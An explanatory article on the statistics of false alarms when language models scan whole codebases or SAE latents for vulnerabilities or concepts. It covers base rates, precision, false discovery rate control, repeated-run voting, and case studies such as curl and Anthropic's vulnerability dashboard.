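# Controlling false discoveries when AI models scan whole codebases or model internals

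## Why a scan of everything produces so many false alarms

A sweep is a scan that applies the same test to every unit of a system, once or many times. In software, the unit is usually a file or a function, and the test asks whether it contains a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). In a neural network, the unit is an internal component, and the test asks whether it is related to some concept or behaviour. Programs that match code against hand-written rules have swept codebases for decades. Language models can now read the code instead, fast enough to cover a whole operating system in a weekend, and researchers have begun to sweep the insides of language models as well. Both kinds of sweep produce a list of candidates, which are units that the test has flagged but nobody has yet confirmed. Most of that list can be false even when the test rarely makes a mistake, because a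 small error rate across many units can produce more false candidates than there are real ones to find.

### A kernel and a layer of neurons

Fort's *System Over Model* gives an example of a code scan. A small OpenAI model read the roughly 35,000 files in the kernel (the core program) of the FreeBSD operating system one at a time, with the same prompts for each.

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms those lists in a series of layers. A neuron is one element of a layer, and its activation is the number it takes when the model processes a given text. A single neuron often activates in several unrelated contexts. Researchers usually hypothesize that this happens because the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. To separate these mixtures, researchers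 train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the original activations from that list. A penalty during training pushes nearly all the numbers in the list to zero for any one text. Each entry in the list is an SAE latent. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a grammatical structure, so researchers often interpret a latent as a concept.

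A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a single layer can have tens of thousands of latents. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small research model Pythia-70M, to find which latents carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. Enkhbayar cut the list to the 512 most active latents before testing. A full sweep would test all 32,768, comparing each latent's activations on thousands of labelled sentences with the labels.

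### From error rates to precision

People often confuse four rates that matter here. The base rate is the share of all units that have a real problem. Recall is the share of real problems that the scan flags, and the false positive rate is the share of problem-free units that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged candidates that are true findings, meaning they meet a definition of a real problem fixed before the scan began. Someone who has to review the flagged candidates cares mostly about precision.

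Suppose that 35 of a kernel's 35,000 files contain a real bug, a base rate of 0.1%. The scanner has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds like a decent scanner. On average it produces these counts (rounded):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 24.5 | 10.5 | 35 |
| No bug | 350 | 34,615 | 34,965 |
| Total | 374.5 | 34,625.5 | 35,000 |

Precision is 24.5 out of 374.5, or about 6.5%, which means about fourteen false alarms for every real bug flagged. *False Discovery Rate Control*, a textbook chapter on large-scale testing, uses the same kind of table and notes that classical statistics works along the rows, where each calculation concerns only the clean units or only the affected ones. Recall and the false positive rate are calculated this way. Precision is calculated down the "Flagged" column, so it depends on how many units each row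 holds, and here one row holds a thousand times as many as the other.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A file picked at random has a bug and gets a flag with probability πr. It has no bug and gets a flag anyway with probability (1 − π)f. There is no other way onto the list, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the kernel's numbers, that is 0.0007 / (0.0007 + 0.00999), the same 6.5%. The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the scan, the odds that a given file has a bug are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 70 here. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it only raises the odds to 70 to 999.

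Better recall hardly helps. A scanner that caught all 35 bugs at the same false positive rate would have a precision of 9%. Reaching 50% takes a false positive rate near 0.07%, at which the 34,965 clean files produce 24.5 false alarms, as many as there are true ones. For 90%, the rate has to fall to about 0.008%, or fewer than three false alarms in the whole kernel. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and that the required rate may be unattainable.

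The base rate matters just as much. With recall held at 70%, precision works out as follows:

| Base rate | False positive rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.5% | 41% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 41% | 88% |
| 10% | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row may be misleading because benchmark designers often make half their samples vulnerable. Precision on such a benchmark is a poor guide to precision on a kernel, where a much smaller share of the code is vulnerable.

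### What scanners have achieved

A recall of 70% at a 1% false positive rate is a generous assumption for a model that sees one function and returns a score. In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a set of small open models to score functions this way and tested them on 7,270 functions from open-source projects, 322 of them vulnerable. At a 1% false positive rate, with the threshold set using the test answers, the system found 33 of the 322 (10% recall) and raised 69 false alarms. A commercial scoring model found 7. The system's precision was still 32%, because 4.4% of the functions in the benchmark were vulnerable. In the kernel, where the base rate is 0.1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%.

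General-purpose models that have to give a yes-or-no verdict can have much higher false positive rates. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 on a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions. The models flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions, and two of them labelled 69% of all the functions vulnerable. The paper comes from a company that builds a specialised competitor, which did best, with a false positive rate of 9.7% and a precision of 90%. Even if that result is accurate, the same error rates would put the competitor's precision below 1% in the kernel example.

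False-alarm rates vary more widely in scans of whole projects. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tools, some built on language models and some traditional, over 24 open-source projects or modules. Of 6,442 sampled warnings, 5,896 (92%) were false. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did most of the labelling, and people checked samples of its work. For the best tool, about 9% of warnings on C and C++ code were false.

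Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, report even better figures for agents, which are models that can search the code and follow up their own suspicions. Across 24 configurations on one production codebase, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports failed confirmation. Galea Curmi and Wilde call this a "false-report rate", which is close to one minus precision. A false positive rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many places in a live codebase are free of bugs. Their set-up also had advantages over a blind sweep, because each model re-examined its own findings and threw some out, and a pattern-matching step had first narrowed the code to about 150 candidate files. The models together found 265 distinct confirmed security flaws in those files, so flaws were too dense for the arithmetic of the kernel example to apply.

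### P-values and error rates for a whole sweep

A test on a latent produces a number, such as a correlation, and someone has to decide how large it must be to count. The null hypothesis is that the unit does not have the property tested for, in this case that the latent's activations are unrelated to sentiment. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Flagging every latent with a p-value of 0.01 or less therefore sets the false positive rate at 1%. If none of the 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, the sweep would still flag about 328 of them, or about 1,640 at the customary threshold of 0.05. The false positive rate is different from one minus precision, which is the share of flagged latents that are false positives, and the kernel example shows how much the two can differ. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not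 mean that a finding has a 1% chance of being false.

Two other rates describe a sweep as a whole. The family-wise error rate is the probability that a set of tests produces at least one false finding. With 350 false alarms expected in the kernel, at least one is almost certain, and keeping the family-wise error rate below 5% would require a false positive rate of around one in 700,000. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when none are reported. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed controlling the FDR in situations such as screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads do little harm but too many burden the confirmation work that follows. Correction procedures can hold either rate at a chosen level.

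The FDR is an expected value, an average over imagined repetitions of the whole sweep. The share of false findings on one actual list, which is one minus the observed precision, can be higher or lower. A procedure that keeps the FDR at 10% can return a list with no errors one week and a list that is 30% wrong the next. No procedure can guarantee a limit for every list, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out, because if the system has no real problems, even one reported finding makes the list 100% false. In that case the FDR is the probability of reporting anything, which is also the family-wise error rate.

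### What low cost changes

Fort says the model fees for an entire weekend came to under $100, including the FreeBSD scan, a scan of a second kernel and all the benchmark runs. Stronger models cost more but are still cheap compared with skilled labour. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the operating system OpenBSD that cost less than $20,000 in total.

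When scanning each file costs something, people choose which files to scan, but a cheap model makes it easy to scan them all. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for its chance of holding an interesting bug, then worked down from the top. Such a ranking raises the base rate of bugs among the files the model reads. Suppose that 30 of the kernel's 35 bugs are in the likeliest 3,500 files. Scanning only those files yields 21 real bugs and 35 false alarms, a precision of 38%. Scanning the other 31,500 files adds 3.5 real bugs and 315 false alarms.

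Low prices also encourage people to repeat scans. Someone might run the scanner five times on each file and keep whatever any run flags. If the runs' errors are independent, recall rises to nearly 100%, but the false positive rate rises to 4.9%. The list then contains nearly all 35 bugs and about 1,700 false alarms, so precision drops to 2%.

The evidence that cheaper models produce more false reports is mixed. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that Google's small Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had a false-report rate of 34%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at 11 cents per confirmed vulnerability, had a lower rate (10.6%) than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at $1.34 (15.8%). Because price is a poor guide to the false-report rate, anyone planning a sweep should measure that rate for the model they intend to use.

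The way people ask the question also affects how many false alarms they get. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. If you ask a model for bugs, Cloudflare writes, "it will find them, whether the code has any or not". Findings hedged with "possibly" or "could in theory" vastly outnumbered the solid ones, though Mythos Preview hedged less than earlier models. Cloudflare considers this bias reasonable in a tool for exploration but ruinous in a queue that people have to work through. It also saw consistently more false positives in languages that leave memory management to the programmer, such as C and C++, than in languages that do not. A scanner's false positive rate therefore varies with the code, and a rate measured on one project may be wrong for the next.

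A person has to review every candidate, and that review has not become cheaper as scanning has. If an engineer needs an hour per candidate, the kernel list takes about 374 hours, of which 350 go to files with nothing wrong. Anthropic has the same problem at a larger scale. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by 22 May 2026. About 91% of those were real vulnerabilities, but the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of reviewers. It has not yet told the software's maintainers about some vulnerabilities it has already confirmed by hand, because neither its own staff nor its partners have the capacity to handle them.

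## Deciding what counts as a true finding

Precision, recall and the false positive rate all depend on knowing which units really have the problem. The kernel example assumed that 35 of the 35,000 files did. On a real codebase people disagree about this, and the definition they choose can change a scanner's measured precision more than a better model would. A reviewer might call a candidate true if the code is wrong, if an attacker can reach the fault, if the fault crosses the project's security boundary, if nobody has reported it before, if it is severe, or if the maintainers will fix it. Many candidates pass some of these tests and fail others. The tests are different for a latent inside a model, where a reviewer might require only that it correlate with a concept, or also that it affect what the model does.

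### Two scans of curl

curl is a program and software library that transfers data over the internet. It consists of about 176,000 lines of C code and has more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project in May 2026. The resulting report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", where "confirmed" meant that the model had gone back to the source code and checked each candidate again. curl's security team spent several hours on the five and kept one, a vulnerability of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The remaining three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, so the team classed them as false positives. The report also contained about twenty bugs that the model did not claim were vulnerabilities, and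 Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

In November the project received a much longer list from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up for it. The email reported 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, including the medium one, which it downgraded to low. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report described the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The team had not yet analysed another 23 findings that Anthropic itself had labelled as ordinary bugs.

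The precision of each list depends on which of these verdicts count as true:

| What counts as true | May 2026 (5 claims) | November 2026 (45 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a problem of some kind | 2 (40%) | 41 (91%) |
| curl accepts it as a vulnerability | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| curl rates it medium or higher | 0 | 0 |

The November scan did much better than the May scan by the first definition and worse by the second. Five claims are too few for a fair comparison, but the precision of the November list alone is either 91% or 11%, depending on the definition.

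Stenberg concludes that the November reports were of high quality but labeled far too many findings as vulnerabilities. About 80% of them turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Stenberg (2026) gives the spring confirmation rate as 15–16% in *High-Quality Chaos*. The drop to 11% is hard to interpret because the team had meanwhile tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities and now rejects more of the far-fetched ones, so even an unchanged scanner would have lost precision.

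### From wrong code to a vulnerability

Even the loosest definition of a true finding, that the code is wrong, requires some statement of what the code should do. The three false positives in May were about real behaviour, but the team rejected them because the documentation already describes it.

A fault is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can reach it in a configuration that somebody uses. AI models are good at finding strange sequences of options that make curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. As Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, curl's maintainers mark such a report NONE if it poses no security risk, or a risk below the lowest severity level, and treat it as an ordinary bug.

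A real bug does not always count as a vulnerability. For example, curl had a bug in how it checked certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. It could accept the wrong certificate if the site's name began with a dot. The team fixed the code in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, because the internet's naming system does not allow such names and an attack would mostly require access to the victim's own system. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes, and MITRE agreed with curl in June 2026.

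A security boundary separates what an attacker can already do from what the software has to prevent. Some projects define their boundaries in a document called a threat model. Under *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, an ordinary user must not be able to read other users' private data or crash the machine. The document excludes anything the administrator does with full privileges, bugs that require a maliciously crafted file-system image, and ways around a protective measure that don't lead to a demonstrable attack. The kernel's developers still want reports of these problems and fix them where they reasonably can, but they handle them as regular bugs.

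Projects differ on which bugs count as vulnerabilities. A bug that lets an ordinary user crash the Linux kernel is a vulnerability, but under curl's vulnerability disclosure policy, a bug that lets a malicious server crash curl usually is not, because such a server can already cause as much disruption by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data. A model that applies the same rule about crashes to both projects will misclassify crashes in one of them.

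Narrowing the definition of a true finding can also lower a scanner's precision and raise its false positive rate. Suppose that 350 of the kernel's 35,000 files contain a bug, and only 35 of those contain a vulnerability. The scanner cannot tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, so it flags 70% of the files in both groups, along with 1% of the clean files. Of the roughly 592 files it flags, 245 contain a bug, for a precision of 41%. If only vulnerabilities count, the expected number of true findings drops to 24.5 and precision to 4%. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.6% because the ordinary bugs it flags now count as mistakes.

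Whether maintainers fix a problem is a poor substitute for these tests. curl's policy is to fix all known bugs, so a fix there does not show that the problem was a vulnerability. If a problem goes unfixed, the maintainers may just be busy.

### What Anthropic counts as valid

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it showed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid. The table compares these figures with those for May, which come from Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing and SecurityWeek's coverage of it. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

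| | Candidates | Reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 1,752 (28%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| May, all severities | 23,019 | 1,900 (8%) | 1,726 (90.8%) |
| November, all severities | 37,966 | 6,376 (17%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |

The 94.2% describes only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic prioritises severe ones for review. In the May figures, roughly nine in ten reviewed candidates had a high or critical rating from the model, compared with 27% of all candidates. The precision of the whole list would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate in November were false, and 99% if every one were valid. The few lower-rated candidates that reviewers had reached by May seem to have been valid about as often as the rest, which is some reason to expect a figure nearer the top of that range. Reviewing a random sample of the remainder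 would give a proper estimate.

Anthropic has also sent maintainers 3,225 findings that the firms had not checked, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. These are 63% of the 5,087 findings it has disclosed, and Anthropic warns that some may be false positives.

A finding is "valid" on the dashboard if a firm decides that the bug is real. Valid findings include duplicates of already reported bugs and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model. Curl's November list scored 91% under a definition close to this one, and the firms might well have counted some of its 36 ordinary bugs as valid. The firms' rate of 94% and the curl maintainers' rate of 11% can therefore both be accurate.

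Anthropic describes the number of valid findings as only one proxy for impact, so the 94% does not measure usefulness. It considers the number of patches a more reliable proxy, though a slower one. By November maintainers had patched 629 findings, about 12% of those disclosed. That share is not a measure of precision, because many reports were recent and maintainers have limited time.

### VulnCheck's criticism and the dispute over severity

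*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's figures about five months into the Glasswing project. Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report had 2,736 entries at that point, with 202 listed as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate. These counts led Garrity to question the 91.4% valid rate Anthropic was then claiming. Garrity saw the same pattern in curl's experience in May.

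Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains how withdrawals can outnumber fixes when the valid rate is 91.4%. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if the finding duplicates a known issue, or if someone edits the details and creates a new entry. Only a retraction suggests that the bug was not real. The number of fixes also depends heavily on how quickly maintainers work. Still, having more withdrawals than fixes suggests that maintainers were getting less out of the findings than the valid rate implies.

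Garrity was right to be concerned about duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Garrity also noticed that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched when the ledger listed 202 as fixed. The published definitions don't obviously explain that gap.

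Claude tends to rate findings as more severe than maintainers do. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it runs. This may well explain the gap, but Claude's rating is still unreliable for deciding which findings to fix first. Garrity (2026) had already complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic does not publish the factors behind each rating, so outsiders cannot tell where the ratings diverge.

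The security firms also lowered many ratings in May. Of the 1,752 candidates the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 62.4% at that level and found another 28% to be real but less serious. The November dashboard shows closer agreement: Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. That comparison covers only findings on the ledger, so it probably leaves out most of those the firms rejected. Claude's top rating was still unreliable, because the firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, though they rated most of the other findings high.

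People disagree about the severity of vulnerabilities even when AI isn't involved. In December 2024 curl published a vulnerability that it rated low, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it critical, at 9.1 out of 10, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2024. CISA used CVSS, a standard scoring system that curl's maintainers reject as broken. If a team includes severity in its definition of a true finding, its measured precision will depend on whose severity ratings it uses.

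Severity does affect the value of a sweep, however. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner found a flaw in curl that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A count of findings gives this flaw the same weight as each of the five minor ones from November, but Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the team shortened its release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out.

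### Merging duplicates before counting

Suppose a scanner produces 100 reports. Sixty describe the same ten real bugs, and each of the other forty is a different false alarm. Precision is 60% if every report counts, but only 20% (10 out of 50) if each distinct claim counts once. Duplicates can make a scanner look better than it is when conspicuous bugs turn up in many reports and false alarms are more scattered. They can also make it look worse, if a model makes an error about one widely used function and raises the same false alarm everywhere the code calls it. Because duplicates can distort precision in either direction, both true and false claims need merging.

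The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) offer a usable test for counting two problems separately, which is whether they are independently fixable. The older *CVE Counting Rules* explain that this means someone could write a fix for one bug alone, even if the developers fix both together. If one condition causes harm only when another occurs, the two count as one vulnerability. The current rules give the example of a program that writes past the end of a block of memory, but only after a number grows too large for the space reserved for it.

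To apply the test, a reviewer can write the narrowest fix for one candidate, run the other candidate's reproducer (a script that triggers the fault), and then repeat the process with the candidates swapped. If each fault still occurs after the other is fixed, there are two bugs. The fixes must be narrow because a broad one, such as switching off a whole feature, would make unrelated bugs look like duplicates.

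Counting public identifiers is not a reliable way to count true findings, because the two don't match one to one. On Anthropic's dashboard, three findings in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP have a total of four CVE records, and all three appear under each of three GitHub advisories. One FreeBSD finding combines two faults and has two CVE records.

A candidate can also duplicate someone else's discovery. Garrity found 18 entries on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Linux creator Linus Torvalds has complained that AI-detected bugs have made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Reporters cannot see each other's private reports, which makes the duplication worse. A bug that someone else has already found is still evidence that the scanner works, so it should count towards precision but not as a new discovery.

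### A definition to write down before the sweep

A team that defines a true finding after seeing the candidates can choose the definition that makes the scan look best. Writing the definition down first may also improve the scan. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, scanned 230 of its code repositories. Before the scan, 75 project committees wrote threat models, and the foundation's security team reviewed them. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that a scan with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than a scan without one and let projects limit findings that fell outside the model. It does not give a precision for either kind of scan.

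For a networked program, the definition could read as follows:

1. **Scope.** We scan one named release in its default build. Test code, experimental features and debugging tools are out of scope.
2. **True finding.** Someone who controls only the network traffic can use the fault, in a configuration that our documentation supports, to read or change data, run code, or make the service unavailable to other users. Documented behaviour does not count.
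3. **Evidence.** A reviewer who did not produce the report has triggered the fault on the named release.
4. **Verdicts.** Each candidate ends up as a true finding, an ordinary bug, not a bug, or unresolved. We publish all four counts, and unresolved candidates never count as true.
5. **Duplicates.** Two candidates are one finding unless someone could fix each without fixing the other. We merge false candidates that rest on the same mistake. Bugs that were already known count towards precision but not towards new discoveries.
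6. **Severity and fixes.** The maintainers rate severity after the verdict. We record the rating, and whether a fix exists, separately from the verdict.
7. **Changes.** If we change this definition during the review, we judge every candidate again under the new one.

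## Running the model many times on the same unit

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same file with the same prompt can reach opposite verdicts. Repeated runs can be combined by union or by vote. The union rule reports every unit that at least one run flags, while a vote reports only the units that at least m of the k runs flag. The union misses fewer bugs but collects the false alarms of every run, whereas a vote discards false alarms that don't recur. Voting works very well if the model's mistakes are random, but much less well if it repeats them in every run.

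### Union and vote when runs are independent

Let p be the probability that a single run flags a particular unit. For a unit with a bug, p is the recall, and for a clean unit it is the false positive rate. If the runs are independent, all k of them pass over the unit with probability (1 − p)^k, so the union flags it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a vote, start with one particular set of j runs. These runs flag the unit, and the other k − j do not, with probability p^j (1 − p)^(k−j). There are C(k, j) ways to choose j runs out of k, so the probability of exactly j flags is

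C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j)

Summing this from j = m to j = k gives the probability that the vote reports the unit. This is the tail of the binomial distribution, and with m = 1 it equals the union formula.

In the kernel example, the scanner has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 35 of the 35,000 files contain a bug. Ten independent runs give these expected results:

| Flags needed out of 10 | Real bugs reported | False alarms | Precision |
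|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 35.0 | 3,343 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 35.0 | 149 | 19% |
| 3 | 34.9 | 4 | 90% |
| 4 | 34.6 | 0.07 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 22.7 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

Taking the union of all ten runs raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 9.6%. Requiring seven of the ten runs to flag a file removes practically every false alarm but keeps only 65% of the bugs, fewer than a single run finds. Requiring only three or four flags, less than a majority, does much better because it still separates clean files, which get 0.1 flags on average, from buggy ones, which get seven.

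### Files that fool the model every time

Most real scanners would not do this well. Suppose the model flags 0.5% of the clean files, about 175, in every run because they look so much like vulnerable code. It flags the other clean files at random, at a rate that keeps the overall false positive rate at 1%. A single run would look the same as before, with about 350 false alarms. But the 7-of-10 vote now leaves 175 false alarms alongside its 22.7 real bugs, for a precision of about 11.5%. A 3-of-10 vote raises precision to 17% because it keeps nearly all the bugs. Raising the threshold above 7 lowers precision further, and a unanimous vote reports one real bug and the same 175 false alarms.

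Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gives an example of such an error. Six small models each examined a FreeBSD function with a known vulnerability three times, and every run found it. They then examined the patched function. Three of the models still reported a vulnerability in all three runs, and only one model got all three right. Many of the false reports were based on the claim that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative number, but the variable cannot be negative. A 2-of-3 vote would have corrected one model's single mistake, but another model was wrong in two runs, and the vote would have discarded its one correct answer.

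### Overdispersion

Most units probably fall somewhere between these extremes, with some fooling the model often and others rarely. The number of flags per unit then varies more than the binomial formula predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. The beta-binomial model describes it by giving each unit its own probability of being flagged, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). Once a unit has its probability, its runs are independent. If the average probability is μ, the number of flags in k runs has variance

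kμ(1 − μ) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ = 1/(κ + 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same unit, and κ, the concentration, measures how alike the units are. When κ is very large, ρ is close to zero and the binomial formula holds. When κ is close to zero, the model flags each unit nearly always or nearly never, so further runs repeat the first one. With a 1% false positive rate in the kernel, a 7-of-10 vote would leave about 6 false alarms at κ = 6.8 and about 170 at κ = 1.

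Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran the same scan ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library. Rules derived from past security fixes picked out 8,115 places in the code, and a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, judged each one. The number of locations reported was fairly stable, between 125 and 147 per run, but the locations themselves varied. Of the 243 distinct locations reported, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. If all 243 had been equally likely to be flagged, we would expect fewer than one to appear in all ten runs and about one to appear in only one. Nobody confirmed these findings by running the code, so the frequencies show how much the verdicts varied, not which were right.

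The model judged small batches of places from the same file together, and when verdicts changed between runs, they tended to change for a whole batch. Among places whose verdict changed, verdicts had a correlation of 0.71 within a batch and essentially none between batches. Counting each place as a separate decision therefore overestimates how much evidence a run provides. Wu and colleagues recommend small batches for this reason.

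Missed bugs can be random or systematic too. The old Pillow version contained 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed, but the scan's rules and filters passed only five of them to the model, so more runs could not have found the other 16. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

Even when the model sees every unit, assuming that runs are independent overstates how much repeated runs can find. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. For the same reason, the near-perfect recall from combining ten runs in the kernel example is probably optimistic.

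### Repeatability in security scans

Voting would work well if false alarms were mostly random and real findings mostly stable. The security company Snyk (2026) found a similar pattern when it ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. Snyk sells a conventional scanner and used that scanner's 44 findings as the reference list. Of the 161 distinct model findings not on the list, 80 appeared in only one run of five, and 22 appeared in all five. Of the 158 that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five.

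If the findings that match the reference list are all true and the rest are all false, the union of the five runs has a precision of 50%. Requiring all five runs to agree raises precision to 86% and keeps 85% of the matching findings. But the list comes from Snyk's own scanner, and some of the other findings may be real. In one project, all 25 runs reported a database attack through a function that only prints its input. In another, all 25 reported a database attack that isn't on the list, and Snyk considers the omission a likely gap in its scanner. A vote would have kept both the false finding and the probably real one.

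Real findings can also vary between runs, especially on larger projects. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), by Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, describes three identical runs on one web application that produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, with only partial overlap. The runs looked for flaws that let users open other people's records. In Semgrep's main experiment, all ten reports of such flaws in this application were real, so the shorter lists probably missed some. Semgrep suspects that agents lose details when they summarise a large codebase to fit it into their working memory.

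Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice and compared only the confirmed vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the vulnerabilities found in either run appeared in both. Keeping only those found in both runs would have discarded many real vulnerabilities.

### Cheap models and the cost of reliability

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies scans that report no findings although the code has a bug. Its benchmark consists of 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, chosen because models detect them on some runs and miss them on others. Fifty language models examined each vulnerability ten times, for 25,000 trials. The study fitted a beta-binomial model combined with item response theory, which exam boards use to separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of students. It estimated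 κ at about 6.8. If κ is the concentration defined above, two runs have a correlation of about 0.13, and the number of detections in ten runs has roughly twice the binomial variance.

The best single model would find an expected 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities in one pass. The study's target was at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more. Reaching that target would cost $41 with repeated scans by that model, but less than $1 with a portfolio of cheap models.

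This is good evidence that repeated runs and a mix of models can cheaply raise recall on bugs that models sometimes find. But the selection of vulnerabilities favours repetition because it leaves out bugs that models always miss. The comparison also measures only detection, although each model added to a portfolio brings its own false alarms. If an engineer needs an hour to check each candidate, one extra false alarm could cost more than the $40 saved. A cheap portfolio may still be the better choice, but the study's prices aren't enough to show that.

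### Do different models make different mistakes?

An error that one model makes every time might not fool another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact probability that two models with false positive rates p₁ and p₂ both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap when they have correlation ρ. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false statements, partly by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different developers' families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from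 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share rose slightly.

Those numbers do not carry over directly to a sweep, where false positive rates are much lower. Two scanners with false positive rates of 1% would share 3.5 false alarms in the kernel if their errors were independent, about 128 at a correlation of 0.36, and about 93 at 0.26. At this low rate, nearly all the shared false alarms come from the correlation, so pairing less similar models could remove a useful number of them. However, 0.26 is not a safe assumption for code.

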